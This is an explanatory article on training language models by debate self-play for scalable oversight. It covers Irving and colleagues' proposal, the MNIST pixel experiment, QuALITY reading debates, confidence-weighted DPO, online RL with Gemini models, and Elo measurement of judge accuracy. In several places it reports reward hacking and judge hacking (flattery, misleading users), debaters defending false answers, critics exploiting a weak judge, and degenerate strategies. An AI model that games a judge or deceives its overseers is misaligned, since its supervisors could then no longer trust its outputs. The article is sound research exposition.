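# Training language models to win debates by self-play, and whether judges become more accurate as debaters improve

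## What is debate training, and why might it help a judge find the truth?

Debate training trains an AI model, now usually a language model, by having two copies of it argue against each other before a judge and rewarding the copy that persuades the judge. The judge can be a person or a weaker model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) to provide training feedback on tasks where the model knows more, or reasons better, than the people supervising it.

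Most ways of shaping a model's behaviour rely on someone who can tell good output from bad. For some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robotic gripper, a person can demonstrate what to do and the model can imitate the demonstration. Other tasks are beyond the person's own abilities but easy to recognise when done well. Someone who can't steer a simulated robot through a backflip joint by joint can still say which of two attempts looks more like one. Supervision becomes harder when the supervisor can neither produce the answer nor check it. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, give the examples of a solution to a graduate-level physics problem, a literature review, and a race condition in a program (a bug that depends on the order in which parts of the program happen to run). Julian Michael, one of Arnesen's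 co-authors, described the problem in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*: "How do you supervise a system to successfully perform a task that you can't?" Researchers call this problem scalable oversight, which Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, define as supervising AI systems that are more intelligent than humans.

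A developer can still train a model on the supervisor's ratings. The model then learns to do whatever earns high ratings, including exploiting the supervisor's systematic mistakes, which is called reward hacking. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), typical results include flattery, bragging and misleading the user, because raters tend to score these too highly. (RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, means training on scores that another model gives.) Reward hacking that exploits a judge's errors is usually called judge hacking.

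### The game

In the 2018 proposal, both debaters see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making brief statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The judge might be told, for example, to choose whoever said "the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss.

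Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. No one lists all the considerations for and against each place, and if Alice abandons Alaska halfway and proposes Hawaii, she loses, since Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. The full case for an answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and a debate follows a single path through it. The hope is that when two strong opponents choose the path, where it ends reveals something about the whole tree.

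Debate training is modeled on self-play in board games. AlphaZero mastered Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. A novice can't tell whether one of its moves is good, but can have a second copy of AlphaZero reply, watch the two play to the end, and see which one wins. Self-play is meant to produce skilled debaters in the same way. Both debaters use the same weights (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts), which keeps them equally strong, and each improvement on one side gives the other a harder opponent to learn from.

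Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training procedure, so once training is over, the model can answer a question without debating. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a 2026 Google DeepMind blog post, Brown-Cohen and Kenton keep only the first debater's opening answer at deployment and discard the rest of the exchange, which served only to make the reward accurate. Debate in this sense also differs from a technique, sometimes given the same name, in which several copies of a model discuss a question until they agree, with no judge to persuade. Many experiments, including those of Carro and colleagues, stage judged debates between finished models and do no further training. These experiments test whether a judge can use a debate, but they provide less evidence about how debates change when models are trained to win.

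### Why honesty might win

The proposal rests on the claim that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A liar has to keep a false story consistent with everything the opponent might bring up, while the opponent only needs to find one flaw. Irving and colleagues built a website where people could try this with a photograph of a cat or a dog. The two players see the photograph but the judge does not, and each player may reveal one pixel. If the honest player marks a small rectangle and says it holds the cat's green eye, the liar has to explain the green some other way, perhaps by calling it a blade of grass. The honest player can then point out that grass should leave more green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, which the liar also has to explain. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie successfully in informal play, but they ran no formal test.

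If the claim is true, Irving and colleagues hope that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing strategy. They also hope that self-play can get close to that equilibrium, and that the resulting model will be about as capable as one trained with no safety measures. These are separate assumptions, and any of them could fail even if the central claim is true.

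Arnesen and colleagues also state that for debate to keep working as models improve, skill at refuting must grow along with general skill at arguing. A model might learn to build a persuasive case faster than it learns to find the flaw in one. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both debaters become honest, lose their skill at exposing lies because there are none to expose, and are then beaten for a while by a copy that has gone back to lying. An argument may also be so tangled that an honest opponent knows it is wrong but cannot show the judge where, a problem known as obfuscated arguments.

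Debate can also fail because of the judge. If a debater opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, the rebuttal may depend on premises the judge rejects. Irving and colleagues also admit that training a superhuman system to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous. They reply that ordinary reinforcement learning can already teach a system to exploit its reward function, and that the obvious ways of making debate less competitive make things worse. For instance, rewarding both debaters when both appear honest would encourage them to agree on a consistent pair of lies. Brown-Cohen and Kenton likewise argue that the judge's verdict is a reliable signal only if both sides are trying as hard as they can to win.

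The theoretical support for debate comes from an analogy with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. The analogy replaces the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this program can answer questions in the class P. If a debater with unlimited computing power gives it a proof to check, it can answer questions in NP. With an opponent added, a two-turn debate can decide whether the first debater has a statement that survives every possible reply, and each further turn adds another layer. With polynomially many turns, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. One example is counting the primes below some enormous number. Alice states a total,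 along with counts for the lower and upper halves of the range that add up to it. If the total is false, at least one of those counts is also false, so Bob picks a false one and Alice splits that half again. They continue until a single number remains, which the judge can test. The theorem assumes optimal play on both sides, which no trained model will achieve, and Irving and colleagues call these arguments "analogies only". In the original framework, the honest debater may also need to simulate an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which a polynomial number is enough, even against a dishonest opponent who uses exponentially many.

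### The pixel experiment

Language models in 2018 were too weak to hold a debate, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. They first trained a small image classifier, the judge, to recognise a digit from only six randomly chosen nonzero pixels, or four in a second version. Two debaters then saw the whole image, and one had to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns choosing pixels to show the judge until it had six or four, and they could not fake a pixel.

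| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy, random pixels | Honest debater wins, liar free to shift | Honest debater wins, liar names a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

The last column has the main result, but it is not quite comparable with the first. When the liar had to commit to a digit in advance, the judge only had to decide between two candidates, whereas with random pixels it had to pick the right digit out of ten. The scoring compensated in the other direction by counting an image as a win for the liar if any of the nine possible lies succeeded. The middle column is a cleaner comparison because the judge again chose among all ten digits and any wrong guess counted for the liar. The gain there is smaller, 15 points with six pixels and 11.5 with four. With four pixels, it almost vanished when the honest player had to move first (51.0%,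 against 48.2% with random pixels). Making the liar commit to a digit in advance clearly matters a great deal.

The debaters in this experiment were untrained and chose their moves by tree search, a method that tries out many continuations before each move. They tried 10,000 per move and had full access to the judge. The experiment therefore approximates ideal play against a fixed judge and leaves open whether training would find such play. The lies that worked clustered on the digits 8 and 9, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. This is probably because debaters could reveal only nonzero pixels, so the honest one could not show a blank spot where an 8 would have had ink.

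### From pixels to stories

Debate is for supervising models that surpass their judges, but an experimenter needs to know the right answers to score the judge. The digit game gets around this problem by using debaters with knowledge that the judge lacks, instead of debaters with capabilities that the judge lacks. Amodei and Irving describe this substitution in OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a blog post that accompanied the paper.

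Much of the later work with language models makes the same substitution using a reading test. For *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) collected 6,737 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, about English texts that average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Most of the texts are stories, largely science fiction. They gave one group of people 45 seconds per question to find the questions that people can't answer by skimming. The 3,360 questions that most of this group got wrong became the hard subset. Readers with unlimited time answered 89.1% of a sample of the hard questions correctly, so the answers can be found by reading the text.

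To turn this into a debate, the experimenters give the story to the debaters but not to the judge, who must choose an answer from the debaters' arguments and the passages they quote. Arnesen and colleagues took this design from an earlier study of human debaters by Michael and others. Their debates set the correct answer to a hard question against the wrong option that readers had rated most tempting. One debate is about why a family in a story is travelling together. The first debater says that they are missionaries out to colonise planets, and quotes a character who looks forward to having plenty of babies there. The second says that they are travelling for money, and quotes the grandfather talking about his hundred million dollars. Each then accuses the other of misreading the quotation.

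Giving the debaters a text that the judge can't see is a convenient stand-in for superior ability, but Arnesen and colleagues caution that it may be a poor proxy for the gaps in reasoning that supervisors will eventually face. Irving raised a similar doubt with Quanta Magazine, asking in what respect the debaters know more. The alternative is to show the judge everything and use a weaker model as the judge, as Kenton and colleagues do with competition-style mathematics.

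The reading experiments also differ from the 2018 proposal in how debaters get their answers. Irving and colleagues wanted debaters to choose their own, so that none would be forced to lie or trained directly to deceive. The QuALITY debates assign the sides, so one debater must always defend a wrong answer. Irving and colleagues had also assigned sides in their own experiment, because if the honest player beats every liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a debater free to choose should end up choosing it. Kenton and colleagues come closer to the original proposal by having one player, the proposer, give its own solution and the other, the critic, attack it.

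The basic measure in assigned-side experiments is judge accuracy, the share of debates in which the verdict matches the known correct answer. It is usually compared with accuracy in consultancy, where a single model argues for one answer with no opponent. Arnesen and colleagues give the consultant the correct side half the time, so a judge who believed every consultant would be right 50% of the time. They regard consultancy as a simplified, worst-case version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. The supervisor hears only one persuasive model and must either accept or reject its answer.

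Debaters earn reward when the judge sides with them, whether or not they are right, so training them to win may not make the judge more accurate. When the sides are assigned, self-play strengthens the defender of the wrong answer as well as the defender of the right one. Arnesen and colleagues found that judge accuracy rose by four percentage points after such training, but Carro and colleagues, who reviewed the debate experiments in October 2026, describe the results as mixed.

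## How is a model trained by debating copies of itself?

Training a model by self-play requires a judge that can score thousands of debates, a model that can already argue passably, and a rule for turning the judge's scores into changes to the model's weights. Arnesen and colleagues describe all three in enough detail to follow the whole process. They had a model debate itself, used the judge's scores to build a fixed set of training examples, trained the model on them, and repeated the process once. Two years later, Kenton and colleagues used online reinforcement learning, where the model generates new debates at every training step. The older method is easier to follow with actual numbers, and several of its ideas also apply to the newer one.

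### Preparing the judge

For the judge, Arnesen and colleagues started from OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo. The public version could pick winners well, but they also wanted a probability for each answer, because a verdict alone doesn't show that a debater has moved the judge from 55% to 90% certainty. The probabilities also had to be calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the answers the judge rates at 70% should be correct. The public version gave overconfident probabilities.

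The judge also tended to agree with whoever was addressing it. In consultancy, it sided with the consultant 72% of the time, even though the consultant defended a wrong answer in half the cases and had not yet been trained to persuade. Debate might therefore beat consultancy merely because the judge was too easily persuaded when it heard only one side.

Arnesen and colleagues dealt with both problems by fine-tuning GPT-4-Turbo, which means continuing its training on a smaller, specialised set of examples. The set held 851 debates and 760 consultancies from two earlier experiments, one by Michael and others and one by Khan and others. Each example paired a transcript with a human judge's verdict and the judge's confidence in it, from 50% to 100%. Roughly one verdict in ten may have been wrong, and the researchers kept these in the set. The model therefore learned to predict a human judge's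 verdict, which may differ from the right answer.

Some of the labels also came from human judges who had read more of the speeches than the new judge saw. For the consultancies from Khan and others, the new judge saw only the first round, but the label was the human verdict after the third, because no earlier verdict existed. Arnesen and colleagues defend this shortcut by arguing that later verdicts are more accurate and that extra rounds had made little difference to judges in earlier work.

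A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token, so a program can read how much probability the judge places on "Debater A" and "Debater B" when it names the winner. Before fine-tuning, these probabilities clustered near 0 and 1. Afterwards they spread out and matched the judge's actual success rate well. Arnesen and colleagues used them as the judge's confidence because they were better calibrated than the confidence score the training examples had taught it to write.

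From then on, the judge's weights stayed fixed. The judge never trained on the new debaters' speeches, so any change in its accuracy as the debaters train must come from the speeches themselves.

### Learning to debate by imitation

The debaters began as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with eight billion parameters, small enough for a university group to train. The standard version can take in about 8,000 tokens at once, but the QuALITY stories can run past 10,000, so Arnesen and colleagues used a version that the company GradientAI had adapted to accept 262,000.

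Before any self-play, Arnesen and colleagues trained this model to imitate existing debates. Supervised fine-tuning of this kind adjusts the model's weights to make an example speech more probable given a prompt. They used 2,574 speeches, of which 564 came from 97 debates between people and 2,010 came from 335 debates between copies of GPT-4-Turbo. Khan and others had generated 32 candidates for each GPT-4-Turbo speech and kept the one that scored best, so best-of-N selection had already filtered these speeches for persuasiveness. Arnesen and colleagues also mixed in 1,716 examples of ordinary instructions and answers so that the model would keep its general ability to follow instructions.

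The model learns by imitation first because the next stage, self-play, compares speeches that the model itself writes. If none of them quoted the story or addressed the question, the comparisons would reinforce little of value.

### Branching debates

Each training debate lasts two turns. In the first, each debater writes an opening speech without seeing the other's. In the second, each reads both openings and writes a follow-up, again without seeing the other's. The judge then reads all four speeches, with the two debaters in random order.

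A single debate of this kind produces one confidence figure for four speeches, so it can't show which speech deserved the credit. Arnesen and colleagues addressed this with branching rollouts (a rollout is one run of the game from a given point to its end). They designated one side as the target and had it write two speeches wherever it would normally write one. In the first turn, the target writes two openings and its opponent writes one, which makes two versions of the debate. In each version, the target again writes two speeches and the opponent writes one. This produces four complete debates, and the judge scores each of them.

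Suppose that the judge's confidence in the target's answer comes out as follows (the figures are invented for illustration):

| Debate | Target's opening | Target's second speech | Judge's confidence in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opening 1 | 1a | 0.90 |
| 2 | Opening 1 | 1b | 0.70 |
| 3 | Opening 2 | 2a | 0.65 |
| 4 | Opening 2 | 2b | 0.55 |

A second speech appears in only one debate, so its score is the confidence in that debate. An opening appears in two debates, so its score is the mean of the two confidences, which is 0.80 for opening 1 and 0.60 for opening 2. The four debates yield three comparisons: opening 1 against opening 2, speech 1a against 1b, and speech 2a against 2b.

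Both speeches in a comparison answer the same prompt and defend the same side. Otherwise the comparison would be a poor measure of debating skill, since a weak speech for a true answer may well win more often than a brilliant one for a false answer. The opponent's speech is also identical in debates 1 and 2, so speeches 1a and 1b face the same opposition. The score of an opening is less reliable because it averages over only two continuations, so one lucky follow-up can shift it a good deal.

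### Direct preference optimisation

Arnesen and colleagues trained the model on these comparisons using an adapted form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and others introduced in 2023. Learning from preferences usually involves training a separate model to predict which outputs people like, then using reinforcement learning to maximise the score that model gives. DPO instead uses the comparisons to update the model's weights directly. Arnesen and colleagues chose it over standard reinforcement learning because it is easier to implement and tune.

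DPO starts from an assumption about how preferences arise, the Bradley-Terry model. Each speech y has a hidden score r(y), and the probability that speech y₀ beats speech y₁ depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₀ beats y₁) = σ(r(y₀) − r(y₁)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 1.4 gives about 0.80.

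The language model also assigns a probability to every speech, written π(y), given the prompt. DPO compares this with the probability under a frozen reference model, π_ref(y), which marks where training started, and treats the change as the score:

r(y) = β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

A speech thus has a high score if training has made it more probable than it used to be. Putting this score into the first formula gives the preference that the model's own weights imply:

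P_θ(y₀ beats y₁) = σ( β log(π(y₀)/π_ref(y₀)) − β log(π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) )

The θ stands for the weights. At the start, the model and the reference assign the same probabilities, so every implied preference is 0.5. If training then doubles the probability of y₀ and halves that of y₁, with β set to 0.5 as in the experiment, the implied preference rises to two thirds. The constant β controls how far the model can move from the reference. With a large β, a small change in the probabilities implies a strong preference, so training tends to move the model less.

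Ordinary DPO takes pairs of outputs in which someone has marked one as the winner and minimises −log P_θ(winner beats loser). This loss keeps falling as that probability approaches 1 and never reaches zero, so the target for every pair is in effect certainty, even when the winner was barely better.

### Using the size of the judge's preference

Labels from people often contain only the winner, but this judge supplies a confidence for each speech, and Arnesen and colleagues changed DPO to make use of it. If C₀ and C₁ are the judge's confidences after the two speeches, they set the target preference to

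P(y₀ beats y₁) = σ(γC₀ − γC₁)

where γ is a constant that determines how sharply a difference in confidence translates into a preference. They used γ = 7 for debate. In the invented example, the openings scored 0.80 and 0.60, so the target is σ(5.6 − 4.2) = σ(1.4), or about 0.80. Ordinary DPO would have used 1. Speeches 2a and 2b, at 0.65 and 0.55, get a target of about 0.67. Had two speeches scored 0.61 and 0.60, the target would be 0.52, which is hardly a preference at all, whereas ordinary DPO would again have used 1 and trained the model on what is probably noise.

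The loss is the cross-entropy between the target and the model's implied preference:

H = −P log P_θ − (1 − P) log(1 − P_θ)

The loss is smallest when the two are equal. For the pair of openings, with β at 0.5, they are equal when the probability of opening 1 relative to opening 2 is about 16 times what it was under the reference model. This requires only a small change per token, because the probability of a speech is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. If the whole change fell on a single speech of 200 tokens, each token would need to become only about 1.4% more probable on average. Any further shift raises the loss again, so training discourages it.

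They added a small supervised term to this loss, with a weight of 0.005, to raise the probability of the better speech. The cross-entropy depends only on the gap between the two speeches, so the model could lower it while making both less probable, as long as the worse one fell further. The extra term discourages this. Nvidia published a nearly identical loss at about the same time, called "Reward-aware Preference Optimization".

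Arnesen and colleagues also tested three ways of putting the judge's confidence into the formula. The first uses the confidence unchanged, so only differences matter, and 0.8 against 0.7 counts the same as 0.2 against 0.1. The second takes the logarithm, so ratios matter, and 0.2 against 0.1 counts the same as 0.8 against 0.4. The third takes the logarithm of the odds, which stretches the scale at both ends, so moving the judge from 50% to 90% counts as much as moving it from 90% to nearly 99%. They trained one model with each version for a single round, adjusting γ so that the preferred speeches carried the same total weight in all three, and had the models debate one another.

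| Reward used in training | Wins against the supervised model | Wins against ordinary DPO | Wins against plain confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of the confidence | 79% | 67% | 41% |
| Logarithm of the odds | 76% | 71% | 42% |

Both transformed versions lost to the one using plain confidence, which Arnesen and colleagues then adopted. But both still beat ordinary DPO about two-thirds of the time or more, so using the size of the confidence gap mattered more than the choice of transformation.

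### Two rounds of self-play

In each round of training, the model debated 1,252 questions from the QuALITY training set twice, once with each side as the target. Each of these 2,504 branching debates produced three comparisons, for a total of 7,512 preference pairs. To produce them, the judge had to score 10,016 complete debates.

The training signal comes only from the judge's confidence, not from the correct answers. Each side takes a turn as the target, so half of the pairs consist of two defences of a wrong answer.

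In the first round, the supervised model wrote the debates. Arnesen and colleagues trained it on the resulting pairs and had the improved model write a second set. They then shuffled both sets together, 15,024 pairs in all, and trained the original supervised model on the mixture, rather than the improved one. The second run of debate training used a lower learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) because this produced a model that won more often. To save memory, they trained low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to the model's existing ones, and left the original weights unchanged. They trained the consultants, which argue without an opponent, by the same procedure, with γ = 10 and a reward for convincing the judge.

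In the debates that produced the training data, the current model argued against an identical copy of itself, not an earlier checkpoint. Different checkpoints later debated each other in a round-robin tournament to measure their skill, but these debates were not used for training. All the checkpoints in the tournament came from the final training run, which used the combined data.

The training data lags behind the model. The examples stayed the same during each training run, and the model's opponent improved only once, between the first and second sets of debates. Half the pairs in the final run show which speeches worked against the supervised model, which the trained model soon surpassed. Those speeches may still be the better ones, but the data includes no test of whether they are.

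### Online reinforcement learning

Online reinforcement learning removes the lag. The model debates itself, the judge scores the debates, the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly, and the adjusted model produces the next debates. Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class this way, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. Their reinforcement learning algorithm is proprietary to Google, but most such algorithms work on a publicly known principle. After the model produces a response, the algorithm computes the response's advantage, which is its reward minus the expected reward (the baseline). It then shifts the weights to make the response more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

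The same model plays both proposer and critic, and only the prompt differs. One prompt asks it to solve a mathematics problem in a way that will stand up to an opponent's scrutiny, and the other asks it to critique that solution. In each role, the model first writes out reasoning that neither the judge nor the opponent sees. Every training batch contains responses from both roles, and all of them update the same weights.

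Sharing weights saves memory, since two separate models would take twice as much. The opponent also improves along with the model, which Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, call an automatic curriculum. Their system uses much the same self-play method to train language models on tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker and a negotiation game, but the rules decide the winner instead of a judge. The drawback is that an adjustment to the shared weights that improves the model's critiques may make its solutions worse. Kenton and colleagues list this among the disadvantages of their approach.

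Kenton and colleagues run the judge eight times on each debate, because its written reasoning varies between runs and its verdict can too. The proposer's reward r is the fraction of the eight verdicts in its favour, and the critic receives 1 − r. If six of the eight favour the proposer, the proposer receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The two rewards add up to 1, so the incentives are the same as in a zero-sum game. Like the calibrated confidence in the 2024 experiment, averaging over eight runs lets the reward distinguish a narrow win from a clear one. Some additional penalties affect only one player. A response without properly marked private reasoning scores −1 regardless of the judge's verdicts, and critiques and rebuttals lose reward if they exceed a word limit, which proved necessary to keep the critic from exploiting the judge.

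### Branching at a single turn

Kenton and colleagues also branch their debates, but at only one turn. For each training problem, a program picks that turn at random. The model plays the earlier turns once, then writes several alternative responses at the chosen turn, all following the same earlier turns. The debate continues separately from each alternative to its own verdict. Training updates the weights using only these alternatives. In a debate with a solution and a critique, about half of the batch therefore trains the proposer and half the critic. If a rebuttal follows, each of the three turns gets about a third.

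Branching at only one turn limits how many endings the judge has to score. Arnesen and colleagues branched at every turn, which is practical with two alternatives and two turns. With eight alternatives at each of three turns, a full tree would have 512 endings, while branching at one turn produces eight. The drawbacks are that each debate provides information about only one turn, and that an early response is judged by a single continuation, whereas a full tree would average over several.

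### Comparing responses within one role

The alternatives at the chosen turn all come from the same player, given the same problem and the same debate up to that point. Comparing them with one another makes the reward informative, because the proposer and critic may have very different chances of winning for reasons unrelated to skill.

Suppose the proposer wins 70% of debates, perhaps because most of its solutions are correct. The two rewards add up to 1, so the average over both roles is always 0.5. If the algorithm used 0.5 as the baseline for both roles, the average advantage would be +0.2 for the proposer and −0.2 for the critic, regardless of how well either argued. With separate baselines of 0.7 and 0.3, the average advantage is zero for each role. A critic that wins unanimously then gets an advantage of +0.7, which reflects how unusual such a win is.

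Liu and colleagues call their version of this role-conditioned advantage estimation. It keeps a running average b of the rewards for each role in each game, and after every game moves it a little towards the latest result:

b ← αb + (1 − α)R, and the advantage is A = R − b

Here R is the reward and α, a number between 0 and 1, determines how slowly the average changes. In the experiments, models trained without the separate baselines stopped reasoning after about 200 training steps and left the reasoning section before each move empty.

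*Breaking the Impasse* (2026), which uses the same technique to train language models on social games, overstates the problem for a constant baseline when it claims that a single shared baseline biases the training signal. Over enough samples, the unwarranted pushes up and down cancel out, because the model can't raise the probability of everything it might write. But a real batch has a limited number of samples, so the pushes add noise, which can be bad enough to derail training.

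In one special case, mixing the roles can remove the training signal entirely. Many current systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of responses and calculates each one's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the spread. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) considers symmetric zero-sum games in which a program scores the same output twice, once as each player's move, and puts both scores into one group. An output that earns r in one role earns −r in the other, so its two advantages are equal and opposite. Because both apply to the same text, the adjustments to the model always cancel exactly. This proof does not cover debate, where a solution and a critique are different texts written in response to different prompts, or systems that keep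 the groups apart. It does show that an implementation of self-play can look reasonable and still teach the model nothing about the game.

### Why a moving opponent makes training unstable

Reinforcement learning is easiest when the task stays the same. When a model learns to solve equations, for example, a method that worked once will work again. In self-play, the reward for a speech depends on the opponent's reply, and the opponent changes with every weight update. A bluff that wins at step 100 may lose at step 200 because the critic has learned to expose it. The baselines also go out of date because they reflect results against an earlier version of the opponent. Because both players share their weights, each update also trains the same model towards two opposed goals.

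Training against an opponent that never changes would avoid these problems, but the model can then learn to beat that opponent without getting better at anything else. Liu and colleagues found that models trained by self-play did better than models trained against a fixed Mistral or Gemini opponent. Similarly, in preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, a proposer trained against a frozen critic did no better than one trained with no critic.

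Kenton and colleagues kept training stable partly by cutting the learning rate to a quarter of what they used for the single-player comparison, so that neither player changed much before the other could adapt. Debate needed more steps to reach its best performance because of this lower rate and because only half of each batch trained the proposer.

Training can fail even when the players don't share weights. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) gave each player its own copy of a small language model, starting with a one-billion-parameter Llama model. In their variant of debate, a prover breaks a claim into smaller claims and an estimator assigns each of them a probability. They updated the estimator at every iteration and the prover at every fifth, so that the estimator could settle before the prover changed again. The estimator also had an easier task than a critic who must persuade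 a judge, because it trained directly on correct labels supplied by a larger model. Even so, the players ended up with degenerate strategies, either exploiting the estimator's weaknesses or exchanging claims that carried no information. Guan and Hou conclude that a game with the right incentives may still have no equilibrium that this kind of training can reach. They also argue that scale alone does not explain the failure, but that is hard to establish with models this small working on texts of several thousand words. The experiment is stronger evidence that such training can collapse than that collapse is inevitable.

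Instability can also be hard to notice. If a proposer's win rate stays at 60% for a thousand steps of self-play, both players may have stopped learning, both may be improving at the same pace, or they may be cycling through the same strategies, as Irving and colleagues feared. Kenton and colleagues could not distinguish these cases from the reward alone, so they matched proposers from various points in training against critics from slightly earlier and slightly later.

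## How is debating skill measured, and what does a win rate show?

A model's win rate against itself can't show whether it is getting better at debate. When two copies of a model argue, one wins and the other loses, so the model's win rate is always 50%, however well it argues. To see whether training has worked, researchers need a different opponent, usually a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) from another point in the same training run.

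### From debates to ratings

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, define a debater's win rate as the share of questions on which the judge picks its answer. This share depends partly on which answers the debater is assigned, because some are easier to defend. They therefore have each pair of debaters argue every question twice, swapping answers the second time, and average the two win rates. A debater is more persuasive than its opponent if its average is above 50%. The judge also reads each debate twice, the second time with the debaters in reverse order, because language-model judges tend to favour one position in the transcript regardless of its content.

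Arnesen and colleagues also swap the answers but score the result differently. A checkpoint wins a question if the judge's confidence in it, averaged over both debates, is above 50%. Suppose the judge gives a checkpoint 90% when it defends the true answer and 20% when it defends the false one. The question is a draw under the first method, because the checkpoint has won once and lost once. It is a win under the second, because the average is 55%. The second method can distinguish two debaters even on questions where the true answer wins whoever defends it, but it also counts a slight edge in confidence as a full win. Win rates from the two studies are not directly comparable.

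Arnesen and colleagues ran a round-robin tournament, in which every checkpoint debates every other, and converted the results into Elo ratings, a system from chess. Each player has a rating E, and the predicted chance that player 1 beats player 2 is

P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula from the training procedure on a different scale. Equal ratings predict a 50% chance of winning, and a 400-point lead predicts odds of ten to one, or about 91%. The ratings are fitted to make the predicted win rates as close as possible to the observed ones. Only differences between ratings matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. Khan and colleagues set the rating of an unmodified Claude 2.1 to zero. Arnesen and colleagues use the ratings to calculate how often each checkpoint should beat an opponent of average strength, and report that as its win rate.

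By this measure, the model that had only imitated existing debates won 31% of the time and the fully trained model won 67%. The formula can be turned around to recover the ratings. A debater that wins a share p against the average opponent stands 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)) points above the average:

- Before self-play training: 400 × log₁₀(0.31 / 0.69) ≈ −139
- After self-play training: 400 × log₁₀(0.67 / 0.33) ≈ +123

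The trained model's rating is 262 points higher than the untrained model's, which predicts that it should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−262/400)) ≈ 82% of their debates. It won 82.5%. With 433 test questions, chance alone could easily produce a difference this small, so a single rating per checkpoint seems to describe this match-up well. This is only a modest check, because the results of this match-up also went into the ratings.

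Khan and colleagues compared 20 debaters. A full round-robin would have required 190 pairings, so they used a Swiss-style tournament, where each player meets the closest-ranked opponent it hasn't yet faced. Four rounds took 40 pairings, each played with the answers assigned both ways. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) uses the same definition of win rate and adds an Elo-style rating.

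### How skill and judge accuracy are related

Self-play cannot measure debating skill, but both studies use it to measure judge accuracy. One copy of the model is assigned the correct answer and the other an incorrect one, and the judge is right whenever it picks the first copy. Judge accuracy in self-play therefore equals the win rate of the copy with the correct answer. If accuracy is 77%, that copy wins 77% of debates and the other wins 23%. The model's average win rate is 50% whatever the accuracy.

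What training does to accuracy then depends on which side it helps. Khan and colleagues give each debater two extra ratings, one for when it defends correct answers and one for when it defends incorrect ones. Write c and w for the same two skills, measured in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). (One unit of log-odds is about 174 Elo points.) When a model debates itself,

judge accuracy = σ(c − w)

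where σ is the function from the previous section that turns a number into a probability. Overall persuasiveness depends roughly on the average of c and w, since a debater spends half its time on each side, whereas accuracy depends only on the difference between them.

Some invented numbers show how far apart the two can be. Suppose the correct side starts with an advantage of 1 unit, which gives a judge accuracy of 73%. To reach 77%, the advantage has to grow by about 0.21, or 37 Elo points. Here are three ways in which training might strengthen the model:

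| Gain when defending true answers | Gain when defending false answers | Wins against its old version | Judge accuracy in self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 1.50 | 77% | 73% |
| 1.60 | 1.39 | 76% | 77% |
| 1.39 | 1.60 | 78% | 69% |

In every row, the trained model beats its old version by almost the same margin, but the judge's accuracy stays the same in one, rises by four points in another and falls by four in the last. A rising win rate therefore doesn't prove that the judge is learning more from the debates, so researchers have to measure accuracy too and see whether the two rise together.

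The formula treats all questions as equally hard. Real questions vary in difficulty, so a gain of four points would take somewhat more than 0.21 units, but equal gains on both sides still cancel out on every question. Accuracy also doesn't measure the judge's confidence, so it stays the same if training only makes the judge more confident in correct verdicts.

Accuracy can even rise because debaters get worse. Khan and colleagues found that language models sometimes concede when they have to defend a wrong answer, probably because developers have trained them to be honest. A model that always conceded would give the judge a perfect score, but only on questions where the model already knew the answer. Small changes in wording can cause concessions. Rewording part of the prompt for consultants made them concede on another 3% of all questions. A debater that concedes loses about half its debates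 once the sides are swapped, so the problem shows up in its win rate even when it doesn't show up in judge accuracy. This is one reason Khan and colleagues recommend tuning debaters for Elo rather than judge accuracy.

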